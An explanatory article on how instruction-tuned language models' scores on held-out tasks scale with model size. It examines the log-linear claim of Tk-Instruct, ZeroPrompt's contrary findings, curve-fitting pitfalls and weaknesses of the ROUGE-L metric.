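# How the performance of instruction-tuned models on unseen tasks scales with parameter count

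## Instruction tuning, unseen tasks and what a log-linear trend claims

Instruction tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on many tasks, each described in words, so that it learns to follow instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), by Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google, defined the method under this name. Its main appeal is that a tuned model may also perform tasks that were not in the tuning data, an ability researchers call cross-task generalization. For example, a model tuned on translation and sentiment analysis may be able to judge whether one sentence implies another when instructed to do so.

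Larger instruction-tuned models tend to do better on unseen tasks, and the open question is how the improvement depends on size. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) reported a log-linear trend for their Tk-Instruct models, whose score on unseen tasks rose by a roughly constant number of points each time model size grew by a constant factor. Most experiments that bear on this claim date from 2017 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, attributes improvements in models since January 2025 increasingly to training after pretraining and to extra computation at the time of use, though developers have also kept building larger models.

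### Parameters, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model is a very large calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. Wei and colleagues compared models with 422 million to 137 billion parameters.

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". In pretraining, the first and by far the larger stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction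 is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 2.30 for 10 percent. The loss is the average penalty, and lower is better. A loss of 1.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 17 percent for the correct token.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and often handles a bare request poorly. Instruction tuning comes next and uses much less data. The 137-billion-parameter model of Wei and colleagues was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens, then instruction-tuned for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. The tuning used about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as pretraining.

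### Holding a task out

The benchmark of Wang and colleagues contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types, one of which is a word-analogy puzzle. Each item pairs an action with a tool, and the instruction is to supply a tool for another action in the same way. The task includes a correct example, in which eat goes with fork and cook with pan, and an incorrect one, in which the answer for wash is "sink". It also includes instances, each a single input with its acceptable outputs. In one instance, cut goes with knife and the model must supply a tool for wash. The acceptable answers are soap, washcloth, detergent and rag.

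Wang and colleagues score their models' free-text answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. If the reference answer is "soap", the reply "soap" scores 100, but "a bar of soap" scores 40 under the usual formula because only one of its four words matches. A sensible reply can therefore get a low score. ROUGE-L is more reliable when averaged over many tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.998 with human judgments across several models.

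The experimenters hold the puzzle out by excluding all its instances from instruction tuning. At test time, the model receives the definition and two correct examples in its input, and its parameters don't change. "Unseen" therefore means absent from instruction tuning. The pretraining text may well contain similar puzzles, and most of what the model encodes about soap and knives comes from that text. Tasks in the tuning data are called held-in tasks.

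A held-out task may not be new to a model that was tuned on similar ones. The benchmark has eight word-analogy tasks, for example, and the eighth would hardly be new to a model tuned on the other seven. Wang and colleagues therefore held out twelve whole categories, containing 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They also removed from training every task that drew on the same source data as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiments. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues at Google had sorted 62 data sets into twelve clusters of similar tasks and held out one cluster at a time, so each test cluster needed its own separately tuned model. Some previous studies had called a task unseen as long as its own data set did not appear in training. When Wei and colleagues tested whether one sentence implies another, they also dropped paraphrasing tasks from the tuning data because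 they considered them too similar.

### Model size, number of tasks, instances per task

An experimenter who wants a higher score on unseen tasks can enlarge the model, collect more tasks, or collect more instances of each task. The last two both enlarge the tuning data, but only more tasks add new kinds of instruction, which is what matters for generalization. For example, 100 tasks with 64 instances each make 6,400 examples. Doubling either the tasks or the instances per task gives 12,800, so a report that the data set doubled doesn't show which one changed. Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of the three quantities, and kept the model at 3 billion parameters while they varied the data.

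### Two curves

A log-linear trend has the formula

score = a + b log10(N)

where log10(N) is the power to which one must raise ten to get N: 8 for 100 million, 9 for a billion. The constant b is the number of points that the score gains for each tenfold increase in size, and a doubling adds about 0.3 b. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line. In a footnote Wang and colleagues gloss the term as "growth at a constant multiplicative rate". That describes the parameters; the score itself grows by addition.

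*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 openly available language models can keep track of a person's mistaken belief. It regressed accuracy on the logarithms of parameter count and number of training tokens, and on whether the model was instruction-tuned. Only parameter count had a significant effect, of about 8 percentage points per tenfold increase. The three factors together accounted for 44 percent of the variation between models, leaving more than half unexplained.

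A power law for the loss has a different formula:

loss = E + A/N^α

E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The rest, A/N^α, is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks, because each tenfold increase in N divides it by 10^α. Formulas like this, fitted to pretraining experiments, are called scaling laws.

In an invented example that illustrates the difference, the score follows the log-linear formula with a = -50 and b = 10, and the loss follows the power law with E = 1.8, A = 505 and α = 0.35. These loss parameters are realistic, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports E = 1.82, A = 478 and α = 0.347 from refitting the data of a well-known 2022 experiment.

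| Parameters | Score | Points gained | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 30 | | 0.80 | 2.60 | |
| 1 billion | 40 | 10 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 50 | 10 | 0.16 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 60 | 10 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 0.09 |

Under the log-linear trend, each tenfold increase in parameters adds 10 points to the score. Each further 10 points therefore takes ten times as many additional parameters as the 10 before, with 900 million for the first step in the table, 9 billion for the second and 90 billion for the third. Under the power law, each tenfold increase removes about 55 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute improvement shrinks from 0.44 to 0.09 and approaches zero as the loss nears E. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the exponent is small in many language-model experiments, so even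 a large multiplication of computing power may lower the loss only modestly.

Ignoring the floor E also distorts the measured exponent. The reducible loss follows a power law, so it forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, but the total loss in the table bends. A straight line drawn from the first total to the last would give an exponent of about 0.05, when the true one is 0.35. Barkeshli and colleagues found a smaller error of this kind in real data, where leaving out E cut the fitted exponent nearly in half for six models of the Pythia family.

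The meaning of E depends on whether the training text grows along with the model. If both grow without limit, E can be read as the inherent unpredictability of language, an interpretation that *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeats from earlier work. If only the model grows, the fitted E also includes the extra loss from training on a fixed amount of text. Such a model is data-limited, and adding parameters improves it little.

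### Why a handful of points cannot settle the shape

A score with a maximum cannot follow a log-linear trend forever. The invented line reaches 100 at 10^15 parameters and would exceed it beyond that, but in practice it should bend sooner. Wang and colleagues estimated a ceiling for their English test by training an 11-billion-parameter model directly on labelled instances of the test tasks, and the model scored 74.3. The invented line crosses that score at about 2.7 trillion parameters, less than a step and a half beyond the table. The ceiling is uncertain because a larger model trained the same way might score higher, but it suggests that the line would plausibly end well before 100.

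Over a short range, the log-linear formula and the power law can be hard to tell apart. If the error (the gap between the score and 100) follows a power law with no floor, starting at 71.2 and shrinking by 17 percent with each tenfold increase in parameters, the scores are 28.8, 40.9, 51.0 and 59.3. The log-linear scores were 30, 40, 50 and 60. No pair differs by more than 1.2 points, a gap that noise could easily hide in a real experiment. At 10 trillion parameters, two tenfold steps past the last measurement, the log-linear formula gives 80 and the power law gives 72.

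Researchers sometimes confuse log-linear trends with power laws. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) measured the quality of a document-search system at six scales between 5,000 and 200,000. The preregistered plan called for a power law, but the analysis fitted a line in log10(N). The paper discloses the switch and warns that its projections to 500,000 and one million need refitting before anyone relies on them. Yet it also presents the good fit of the log-linear formula (an R² of at least 0.89 for two of its systems) as support for power-law scaling. The fit does not support that claim, because a high R² on six points is compatible with either curve.

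Even within the right family of curves, extrapolations can disagree widely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial set of measurements and found two power laws that both came within 1 percent of the best achievable fit. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest measured scale, they differed 74.6-fold in the computation needed to reach the same loss. In four real data sets, curves that fit at least as well as the one from the standard fitting procedure disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. The exponent can also depend on the assumed floor, the supposedly irreducible part of the loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports this dependence and replaces the single power law with a sum of two, whose exponents are about 0.21 for the early, steep part of the curve and 0.03 for the later part. This change lowered the fitted floor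 from 1.04 to 0.11.

Some evidence does favour power laws for the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues compared them with an exponential curve, which flattens faster. The power law's squared error in fitting loss against model size was 5 to 100 times smaller in all but one case. Such comparisons were once rare. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how performance grows with data, describes the power law as only a good candidate because so few of the deep-learning studies it covered used statistical tests or tried other formulas.

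### Three questions for every experiment

These difficulties suggest four questions to ask about any experiment on size and unseen tasks: what the experimenters varied, what they held fixed, which curve fitted the results, and where the gains stopped.

The 41 models in the false-belief study differ in size, training text and tuning, and a regression can only partly separate their effects. Wang and colleagues tuned five sizes of Google's T5 on the same tasks, which isolates the effect of size better but covers only one model family.

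When researchers call a trend log-linear, the number of model sizes they measured and the other formulas they tried matter as much as the label. If they measured five sizes and tried no other formula, "log-linear" is a fair description of those five results but a weak basis for predicting the result at a sixth size.

Gains may stop because a score nears its ceiling or because the data run out, but often they are still continuing at the largest model tested. Whether they stop can also depend on the tasks scored. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), performance on held-in tasks peaked at around 200 tuning tasks and then slipped, while performance on held-out tasks was still rising at more than 1,800.

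## Tk-Instruct: log-linear gains across five model sizes

The evidence for the log-linear claim is five scores, one for each size of T5 that Wang and colleagues tuned on the 757 English training tasks and tested on the 119 unseen ones. T5-small has about 60 million parameters, T5-large about 770 million, T5-XL 3 billion and T5-XXL 11 billion. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) gives 220 million for T5-base.

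Eighty-eight volunteers, some of them students doing it as coursework, submitted the tasks and their definitions, which average 57 words. A typical submission went through four to six rounds of review before the organizers accepted it. For testing, Wang and colleagues drew at most 100 instances from each unseen task, for a total of 11,810 in the English test, according to *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023).

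A system can score well above zero on this test without doing any of the tasks. A rule that copies the answer from one of the examples, whatever the question, scored 28.5. Because the test labels are balanced, that is roughly what random guessing would score on tasks with a fixed set of labels. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 30.2 before instruction tuning. The estimated ceiling is 74.3, so the useful range is about 46 points.

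### Tasks, instances and parameters

To measure the effect of task variety, Wang and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on random samples of the training tasks. Six samples of increasing size gave scores of 43.7, 45.6, 48.4, 51.2, 52.9 and 54.3. The score rose from 48.4 with 128 tasks to 54.3 with all 757, or about 7.6 points per tenfold increase in tasks. They describe this growth as log-linear too.

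Adding instances of the same tasks helped only at first. The score rose from 48.5 to 50.7 to 54.7, then levelled off at 53.7, 53.2 and 53.7 for the larger samples. Wang and colleagues put the saturation point at 64 instances per task, or about 48,000 examples across 757 tasks, compared with 5 million in the full benchmark. But in ordinary supervised learning, error keeps falling as a power of the amount of data. The difference is probably that ordinary supervised learning trains and tests on the same task. Another thousand product reviews would make a model better at judging product reviews but do little for its word analogies.

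The exact figure of 64 may depend partly on the training recipe. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, searched over training settings for the 770-million-parameter model and found that 200 or more instances per task gave better results. Their best score came with 200 instances rather than 800, so they also found a limit, but at a higher number.

Wang and colleagues report that performance improves consistently with model size, with gains that are log-linear in the number of parameters. They note that this contradicts ZeroPrompt, a study from earlier in 2022 that found size mattered little once there were very many tasks.

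| T5 size | Parameters | Score on unseen tasks | Points per tenfold increase, from the size above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 40.1 | |
| Base | 220 million | 42.1 | 3.5 |
| Large | 770 million | 48.0 | 10.8 |
| XL | 3 billion | 54.3 | 10.7 |
| XXL | 11 billion | 62.0 | 13.7 |

The last column divides each gain by the base-ten logarithm of the factor by which the parameter count grew. A perfectly log-linear trend would give the same number in every row. The paper reports scores for the small and base models only as plot labels, without the models' parameter counts.

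### Where the line leads

The score rises by 14.0 points from large to XXL, while the parameter count grows about 14.3-fold. Dividing 14.0 by log10(14.3) ≈ 1.155 gives a slope of about 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters, or 3.6 points per doubling.

The supervised estimate of 74.3 is 12.3 points above the XXL score. At this slope, the line reaches 74.3 at about 114 billion parameters, just over one tenfold increase from XXL, and 100 at about 15 trillion, a little over two tenfold increases later. At 175 billion, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, it gives 76.6, which is higher than T5 scored after training on the test tasks themselves. The extrapolation therefore becomes doubtful at a size GPT-3 had already reached in 2020, before Wang and colleagues drew the line.

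An average score of 100 is unattainable. Even a model trained on labelled examples of writing titles for documents scored only 46 on that task, because a good title can share few words with the reference. On grammar correction, Tk-Instruct with 11 billion parameters already matched the supervised model's score of 88, so a larger model had no gap left to close. The remaining room for improvement was in tasks like word analogies, where Tk-Instruct scored 55 and the supervised model scored 100.

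Current models seem to have much less room to improve on this benchmark. In *SkillSmith* (2026), a study of how to combine learned skills into new ones, the best fine-tuning methods clustered around the same ceiling on ten of its tasks. *SkillSmith* attributes this partly to tasks that are "arguably trivial for contemporary base language models", such as sentiment classification. Repeating the model-size experiment on the same 119 tasks would therefore reveal more about this ceiling than about how performance scales with parameter count.

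### Trading tasks for parameters

The task plot and the size plot use the same test, so their scores can be compared. T5-large tuned on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, and the 3-billion-parameter model tuned on only 128 tasks scored 48.4, so 5.9 times as many tasks roughly made up for a model 3.9 times smaller. Wang and colleagues conclude that collecting more diverse tasks is an alternative to using a larger model.

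If both trends are log-linear and their effects simply add, one formula covers them:

score = 54.3 + 10.7 log10(N / 3 billion) + 7.6 log10(T / 757)

T is the number of tuning tasks, and the slopes come from the steps described above. Halving the model's size while keeping the score constant would require about 2.7 times as many tasks.

The experiment did not test whether the effects of model size and task count are additive. Five sizes and six task counts make 30 combinations, and Wang and colleagues report ten of them, covering every size with 757 tasks and every task count with 3 billion parameters (one combination is in both series). If extra tasks help small models more or less than large ones, the number of extra tasks that matches a given increase in model size will differ for the other combinations.

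The supply of tasks also sets a limit. By the formula, the 3-billion-parameter model would need more than 7,000 English tasks to reach 62.0, but the whole benchmark has 1,040, including test tasks. Volunteers probably could not have written the rest. Researchers soon turned to language models to generate training data, and the gains were small. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), GPT-3 generated instructions for its own tuning, and adding them to the benchmark's training tasks raised GPT-3's score on the unseen tasks from 49.5 to 51.6. *Ensemble-Instruct* reports a gain of 2.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *REFINE-AF* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve generated data, and its models beat the Self-Instruct method in 10 of the 12 test categories.

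### How straight the line is

The slopes in the table rise from 3.5 to 13.7, so the five points curve upward. A straight line through them has a slope of 9.9 and accounts for 97 percent of the variation, but both end points lie above the line and the three middle points below it. A formula in which each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the score by 1.22 leaves less than half as much squared error. When extrapolated, this formula reaches a score of 100 at about 3 trillion parameters, while the straight line reaches it at about 100 trillion.

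Part of the upward bend comes from the 11-billion-parameter model, which Wang and colleagues trained differently from the others. They tuned the four smaller models on GPUs with Hugging Face's software, in batches of 16 examples, for two passes over the data. They tuned the largest on Google's TPUs with Google's T5 software, for 1,000 steps of 1,024 examples each. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) reports that the tuning data had 100 examples per task, or 75,700 in all. The largest model therefore went through the data about 13 times instead of twice, but in 1,000 large updates instead of roughly 9,500 small ones. It is hard to guess whether the different training helped or hurt, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the larger size.

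The score of 62.0 is also in some doubt. The project's code repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *Tk-Instruct* (2022) reproduces, lists 60.07 for the same model. According to a note there, the numbers may differ from the paper's because the team had resampled the test instances and updated the scoring script. But the other seven English scores on the list agree with the paper to within a tenth of a point, so these changes do not explain a two-point gap in a single score. *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions* (2023) also gives a score close to the repository's, 60.0, along with 54.4 for XL, 48.0 for large and 42.6 for base.

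Those four scores lie almost on a straight line. The gains between successive models are 9.9, 10.8 and 9.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, so the lower score for the largest model strengthens the case for a log-linear trend. It also reduces the slope from 12 to about 10. This moves the point where the line crosses 74.3 from 114 billion parameters to about 270 billion, and the point where it reaches 100 from 15 trillion to almost 90 trillion. The lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), prints the original 62.0 and repeats the log-linear claim unchanged.

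Independent results support the middle of the line. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, set aside 76 of the 757 training tasks for testing and tuned T5-large and the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the rest. Averaged over three training runs, the larger model scored 53.6 and the smaller 47.6. The gap of 6.1 points is close to the 6.3 that Wang and colleagues found on different test tasks. It is also much larger than the noise their plots suggest, as the four scores at and beyond the saturation point in the instance experiment differ by at most 1.5 points, with no clear direction.

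The absolute scores are less certain than the rate at which they rise with model size. Kung and Peng retuned the 770-million-parameter model with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the parameters at each step), batches of 128, 200 instances per task and six passes over the data. It scored 52.8, compared with 48.0 for Wang and colleagues' version. The better settings therefore added 4.8 points, about three quarters of the gain from using a model four times larger. Ivison, Bhagia and colleagues (2022), in *HINT*, also retrained Tk-Instruct as a baseline for their own method and found that their versions significantly outperformed the published results.

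If better training settings improved every size by the same amount, the slope would not change. If they improved small models more, because two passes in small batches had left those models further from their best performance, the published slope would be too steep. Checking this would require a separate search for good settings at each of the five sizes.

### What a higher score reflects

ROUGE-L rewards words shared with the reference answer, and in some tasks the input already contains most of them. If the input is "She go to school every day" and the reference answer is "She goes to school every day", returning the sentence uncorrected matches five of the six words and scores 83. On the benchmark's grammar-correction tasks, copying the input scored 87, within a point of the best models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for rewriting and error-correction tasks. It narrows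 the score differences between model sizes, since a small model that copies the input and a large one that corrects it get nearly the same score.

Human evaluation also supports the gain between the two largest models. Crowdworkers compared 600 answers from each system with the reference answers, and judged the system's answer at least as good 64.1 percent of the time for the 3-billion-parameter model and 76.9 percent for the 11-billion one. The sampling error is about 2 points on each figure, so the improvement is real, and at 12.8 points it is larger than the 7.7-point gain in ROUGE-L. The two measures disagreed on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which was level with the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct model among crowdworkers, at 64.6 percent, but 2.2 points behind it on ROUGE-L.

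It is unclear whether the models are following the instructions at all. Kung and Peng removed the task descriptions from the definitions, keeping only the list of possible labels for classification tasks and deleting the definition entirely for other tasks. The 770-million-parameter model, tuned and tested with these stripped definitions, did almost as well as with the originals. They also tuned it on examples whose answers were in the right format but wrong, which made almost no difference with up to 50 instances per task.

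They then calculated that choosing a label at random from the correct list would give 42.6 percent exact matches on the classification tasks. The untuned T5 scored about 13 percent, mostly because only 27 percent of its answers were valid labels. After tuning on a single instance per task, 97 percent of its answers were valid and 43 percent were correct, so nearly all the improvement came from learning to answer in the right form. With 200 instances per task, 52 percent were correct, a modest gain over guessing.

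Kung and Peng's 770-million-parameter model, tuned on ten instances per task, had an overall ROUGE-L of 45.3 and matched 44.3 percent of the classification answers, barely better than chance. T5-small and T5-base scored lower overall, at 40.1 and 42.1, so they were probably close to guessing on the classification tasks too. This may be why the score rises so little between them. If so, the five points form the lower part of an S-shaped curve, which is flat where models guess and steeper where they begin to do the tasks. The curve would flatten again near the maximum score.

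Even the 770-million-parameter model learned the format from one instance per task, which left larger models little to gain there, so the results do not mean that the gains from size are an artefact of format. Yin and colleagues located the gains more precisely by retraining both sizes of T5 with different versions of the task definition, always followed by two correct examples.

| What the model received besides the examples | T5-large | T5-XL (3 billion) | Gain from size |
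|---|---|---|---|
| Full definition | 47.55 | 53.63 | 6.1 |
| Category, domain, type of reasoning and list of labels | 46.79 | 53.21 | 6.4 |
| Definition with its words shuffled | 45.25 | 48.57 | 3.3 |
| Definition without any information about labels | 43.58 | 43.85 | 0.3 |
| No definition | 43.56 | 44.26 | 0.7 |

The larger model was better only when the input contained usable information about the task. Most of the gain was on classification tasks, where the score with full definitions rose from 60.2 to 70.8, compared with 38.3 to 41.2 on free-text tasks. At both sizes, a few labels and keywords did almost as well as the full definition (second row), which supports Kung and Peng's view that models need very little of a carefully written definition. But the larger model benefited far more from those keywords, so the score does measure an ability that grows with size. That ability might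 be better described as working out a task from sparse clues than as following instructions.

Kung and Peng's results with larger models are consistent with this. Removing the definitions lowered the performance of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by about 3 points on both classification and free-text tasks. They tested nothing larger, so their strongest evidence for superficial learning comes from the lower half of the size range.

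The training data may be partly responsible for the superficial learning. In *Task-Specificity Score*, Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026) measured how much each tuning example depends on its instruction by comparing the answer's probability under the true instruction with its average probability under four other plausible instructions for the same input. In many examples the answer fits several instructions about equally well, so a model can learn to produce it without using the instruction. When the tuning budget was tight, models of up to about a billion parameters did better after training on the examples where the instruction mattered most.

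The slope also appears to depend on whether the input includes examples. The 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 45.0 when Wang and colleagues tuned and tested it with definitions alone. *Self-Instruct* lists 46.0 for the 11-billion-parameter model, also tested without examples. That is a gain of one point, compared with 5.7 to 7.7 points with the standard inputs. GPT-3, tuned on the same tasks with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.5, so the slope from 3 billion to 175 billion is only about 2.5 points per tenfold increase.

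These numbers come from separate papers, and GPT-3 is a different kind of model from T5. T5 processes the input with one component and generates the answer with another, while GPT-3 uses a single component for both. Ivison and colleagues found that GPT-2, which is built like GPT-3, scored 8 to 9 points lower than their T5-based models after instruction tuning, so GPT-3's score probably understates what a T5 of that size would achieve. *Ensemble-Instruct* reports scores of about 48 to 50 for MPT, a GPT-type model with 7 billion parameters, which is about the same as GPT-3 at a twenty-fifth of the size. The two Tk-Instruct models are both T5, yet comparing them still shows almost no gain from size when the examples are missing. The slope of 10 to 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters therefore describes T5 models that receive a definition and two worked examples, and it may not hold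 for other inputs.

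## ZeroPrompt: a thousand tasks narrow the gap between small and large models

Earlier in 2022, Xu, Chen and colleagues reported a result in *ZeroPrompt* that seems to contradict the steady gain from size that Wang and colleagues measured. They tuned Chinese-language models of 0.4, 1.5 and 12 billion parameters on tasks from their company's products and tested them on unseen tasks. The largest model led the smallest by 14.3 points after tuning on 100 tasks, but by only 2.1 after 800. They concluded that a developer can collect more tasks instead of building a larger model. Tk-Instruct, however, was trained on 757 tasks and still gained substantially from size.

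### A thousand tasks from sales calls

The company, Recurrent AI, had more than 1,000 labelled data sets drawn from sales conversations in ten domains, such as cars and insurance. The tasks fall into six types, including judging from a transcript whether the salesperson followed a certain script and predicting some aspect of the customer's profile. Xu and colleagues set aside 230 of these production tasks at random for testing and tuned on between 20 and 800 of the rest. They also gathered 80 public Chinese data sets for tasks ranging from sentiment analysis to reading comprehension and summarization, and used 24 for tuning and 56 for testing.

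The models have the same general design as T5. Pretraining for the 1.5-billion-parameter version ran for 100,000 steps, each with 4,096 passages of up to 512 tokens, or about 210 billion tokens of Chinese web text. Tuning was much shorter, with 1,500 steps of 64 instances each, or 96,000 instances in all.

The input for each task contains a short description, the possible answers, the text itself and some trainable numbers specific to that task. It is "zero-shot", meaning it contains no worked examples, whereas Tk-Instruct normally receives two. Most production tasks have a yes-or-no answer and are scored by AUC, the percentage of the time that the model rates a randomly chosen "yes" case as more likely to be a "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

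### More tasks or more instances

The experiment compares adding tasks with adding instances of each task.

| Tuning tasks | Instances per task | Total instances | Lead of 12B over 0.4B | Lead per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 128 | 12,800 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| 80 | 1,280 | 102,400 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 800 | 128 | 102,400 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The last column gives the lead per tenfold increase in parameters. It divides each lead by log10(30) ≈ 1.48, because 12 billion is 30 times 0.4 billion. With 102,400 instances, the lead was three times larger when they came from 80 tasks than when they came from 800. This is the best evidence that the number of tasks matters apart from the number of instances.

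However, adding instances per task also narrowed the gap. With ten times as many instances per task and slightly fewer tasks, the large model's lead fell from 14.3 points to 6.2, which is two thirds of the total fall to 2.1. The contrast with Tk-Instruct, which gained nothing beyond about 64 instances per task, suggests that ZeroPrompt's test tasks closely resembled its training tasks.

The result also differs in kind from a log-linear trend in size. The formula for Tk-Instruct in the previous section simply adds the effects of size and task count, so it predicts the same gap between two models however many tasks they train on. In ZeroPrompt, the effect of size depends on the number of tasks, T. A straight line in log10(T) through the results for 100 and 800 tasks gives

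points per tenfold increase in parameters = 9.7 - 9.2 log10(T / 100)

Under this formula, the gap between small and large models reaches zero at about 1,100 tasks. With more tasks, small models would beat large ones, which is implausible, so the decline presumably levels off.

### Loss on the tasks and loss on general text

Xu and colleagues explain the shrinking gap by comparing losses. Small and large models reached similar loss on the supervised tasks, but larger models had lower loss on general text. On this account, extra parameters keep helping a model predict arbitrary text, while 0.4 billion parameters are already enough to learn a supervised task such as judging whether a salesperson followed a script.

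The comparison of losses plausibly explains why size stops helping on tasks like the ones in training, but it gives no reason to expect the same on tasks of a different kind. Two models can fit the supervised tasks equally well and still differ on unseen tasks, particularly if those tasks require knowledge that the larger model picked up from general text.

ZeroPrompt is best known for a 30-fold saving in compute. Its 0.4-billion-parameter model scored 87 after tuning on 800 tasks, beating the 12-billion model tuned on 200. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameter count for a fixed amount of text, and the larger model has 30 times as many parameters. The saving leaves out the cost of labelling 600 more tasks, which was low for a company that already had the labels but would be much higher for anyone writing and checking the tasks from scratch. The larger model was still ahead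 when both were tuned on 800 tasks.

### "Little impact" and "less impact"

Wang and colleagues dispute ZeroPrompt and accurately quote its first version, in which model size has "little impact on performance" once there are very many tasks. Xu and colleagues later changed the phrase to "less impact". Their conclusion in the first version was already milder than the abstract, describing the gap between small and large models as becoming "less significant" with more tasks.

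The stronger claim, that size has little impact once tasks are plentiful, is false as a general rule, because Tk-Instruct gained 10 to 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The weaker claim is that size matters less with many tasks than with few. Wang and colleagues compared model sizes only with all 757 tasks, so their experiment can't test it. Their estimate of how many extra tasks match a given increase in parameters even supports ZeroPrompt's practical advice that more tasks can make up for a smaller model.

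At 757 tasks, the line through the ZeroPrompt results predicts a gain of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters, about a seventh of what Tk-Instruct showed. The difference in scoring is unlikely to explain this gap, because the two scales have similar useful ranges. AUC has 50 points above guessing, and the Tk-Instruct test has a useful range of about 46.

### Scores near a ceiling

A model already close to the best achievable score has little to gain from extra parameters. Xu and colleagues report the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on 27 of the unseen tasks, alongside those of a T5 model trained directly on each task. The averages below come from these scores.

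| Test tasks | T5 before tuning | Tuned on other tasks | Trained on the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 production tasks | 51.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| 17 public tasks | 30.0 | 56.8 | 69.8 |

On the ten production sales-call tasks, tuning on other tasks closed 96 percent of the gap between the untuned model and the directly trained one. On five of them, the model tuned only on other tasks outscored the directly trained model. On the public tasks, tuning closed only 67 percent of the gap. The largest Tk-Instruct closed 72 percent on its own test, which in this respect is much more like ZeroPrompt's public tasks than the production tasks.

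The estimated ceiling of 90.7 comes from training on a modest number of labels, and a larger model with more labels might exceed it. If the same ceiling holds for all the production test tasks, the smallest model's score of 87 was less than 4 points below it, and the largest model's 2.1-point lead closed more than half of that gap.

A ceiling on scores would also explain why adding instances narrowed the gap almost as much as adding tasks did. Anything that raises the small model's score towards the maximum leaves the large model less room to outscore it.

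### Test tasks close to the training tasks

Models reached this ceiling easily on the production tasks partly because the tasks resemble one another. The random split put all six task types in both the training pool and the test set. Of the 345 customer-profile tasks, for example, 268 were available for training and 77 went into the test. Two of the test tasks, "Return Commitment" and "Promise for Refunding", seem from their names to involve nearly the same question. The Tk-Instruct test, by contrast, consists of whole categories that were absent from training.

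Xu and colleagues tested how far the gains carry over to new domains by holding out three of the ten. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 86.1 on the held-out domains after tuning on 600 tasks, only slightly below the 88.6 it scored on test tasks from familiar domains after tuning on 800.

Scores fell far more when the model faced a new type of task. ZeroPrompt held out news classification and added the other public task types to the training data one after another. Adding intent classification, in which the model works out what a user wants, raised the news score from 17 to 49. Tasks that compare two sentences then lowered it by 7 points, and sentiment analysis, summarization and reading comprehension hardly changed it. Adding news-classification tasks raised it from 50 to 81. On judging whether one sentence implies another, the score rose only from 32 to 39 before it stopped improving.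 Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33.

The paper's own results on public tasks show the same limit. As Xu and colleagues added production tasks, the average score on the public test tasks did not rise steadily. They acknowledge that they mainly studied transfer within task types, and that it is still unclear whether adding tasks consistently improves transfer between types.

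*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that researchers use "diversity" both for the number of tasks from one class and for the number of different classes. ZeroPrompt raised the number of tasks while keeping the mix of types fixed, so most of the gain reflects diversity in the first sense. A thousand questions about sales calls may be less varied than a hundred tasks of many kinds. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents, where more tasks under fixed rules strengthen generalization within the same environment.

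Other work also suggests that the number of training tasks is a poor measure of what they contribute. According to *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, training on a few key tasks, mostly question answering, worked better than training on all of them, and removing those few substantially hurt performance. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (2023) likewise argues that the features of the training tasks may matter more than their number.

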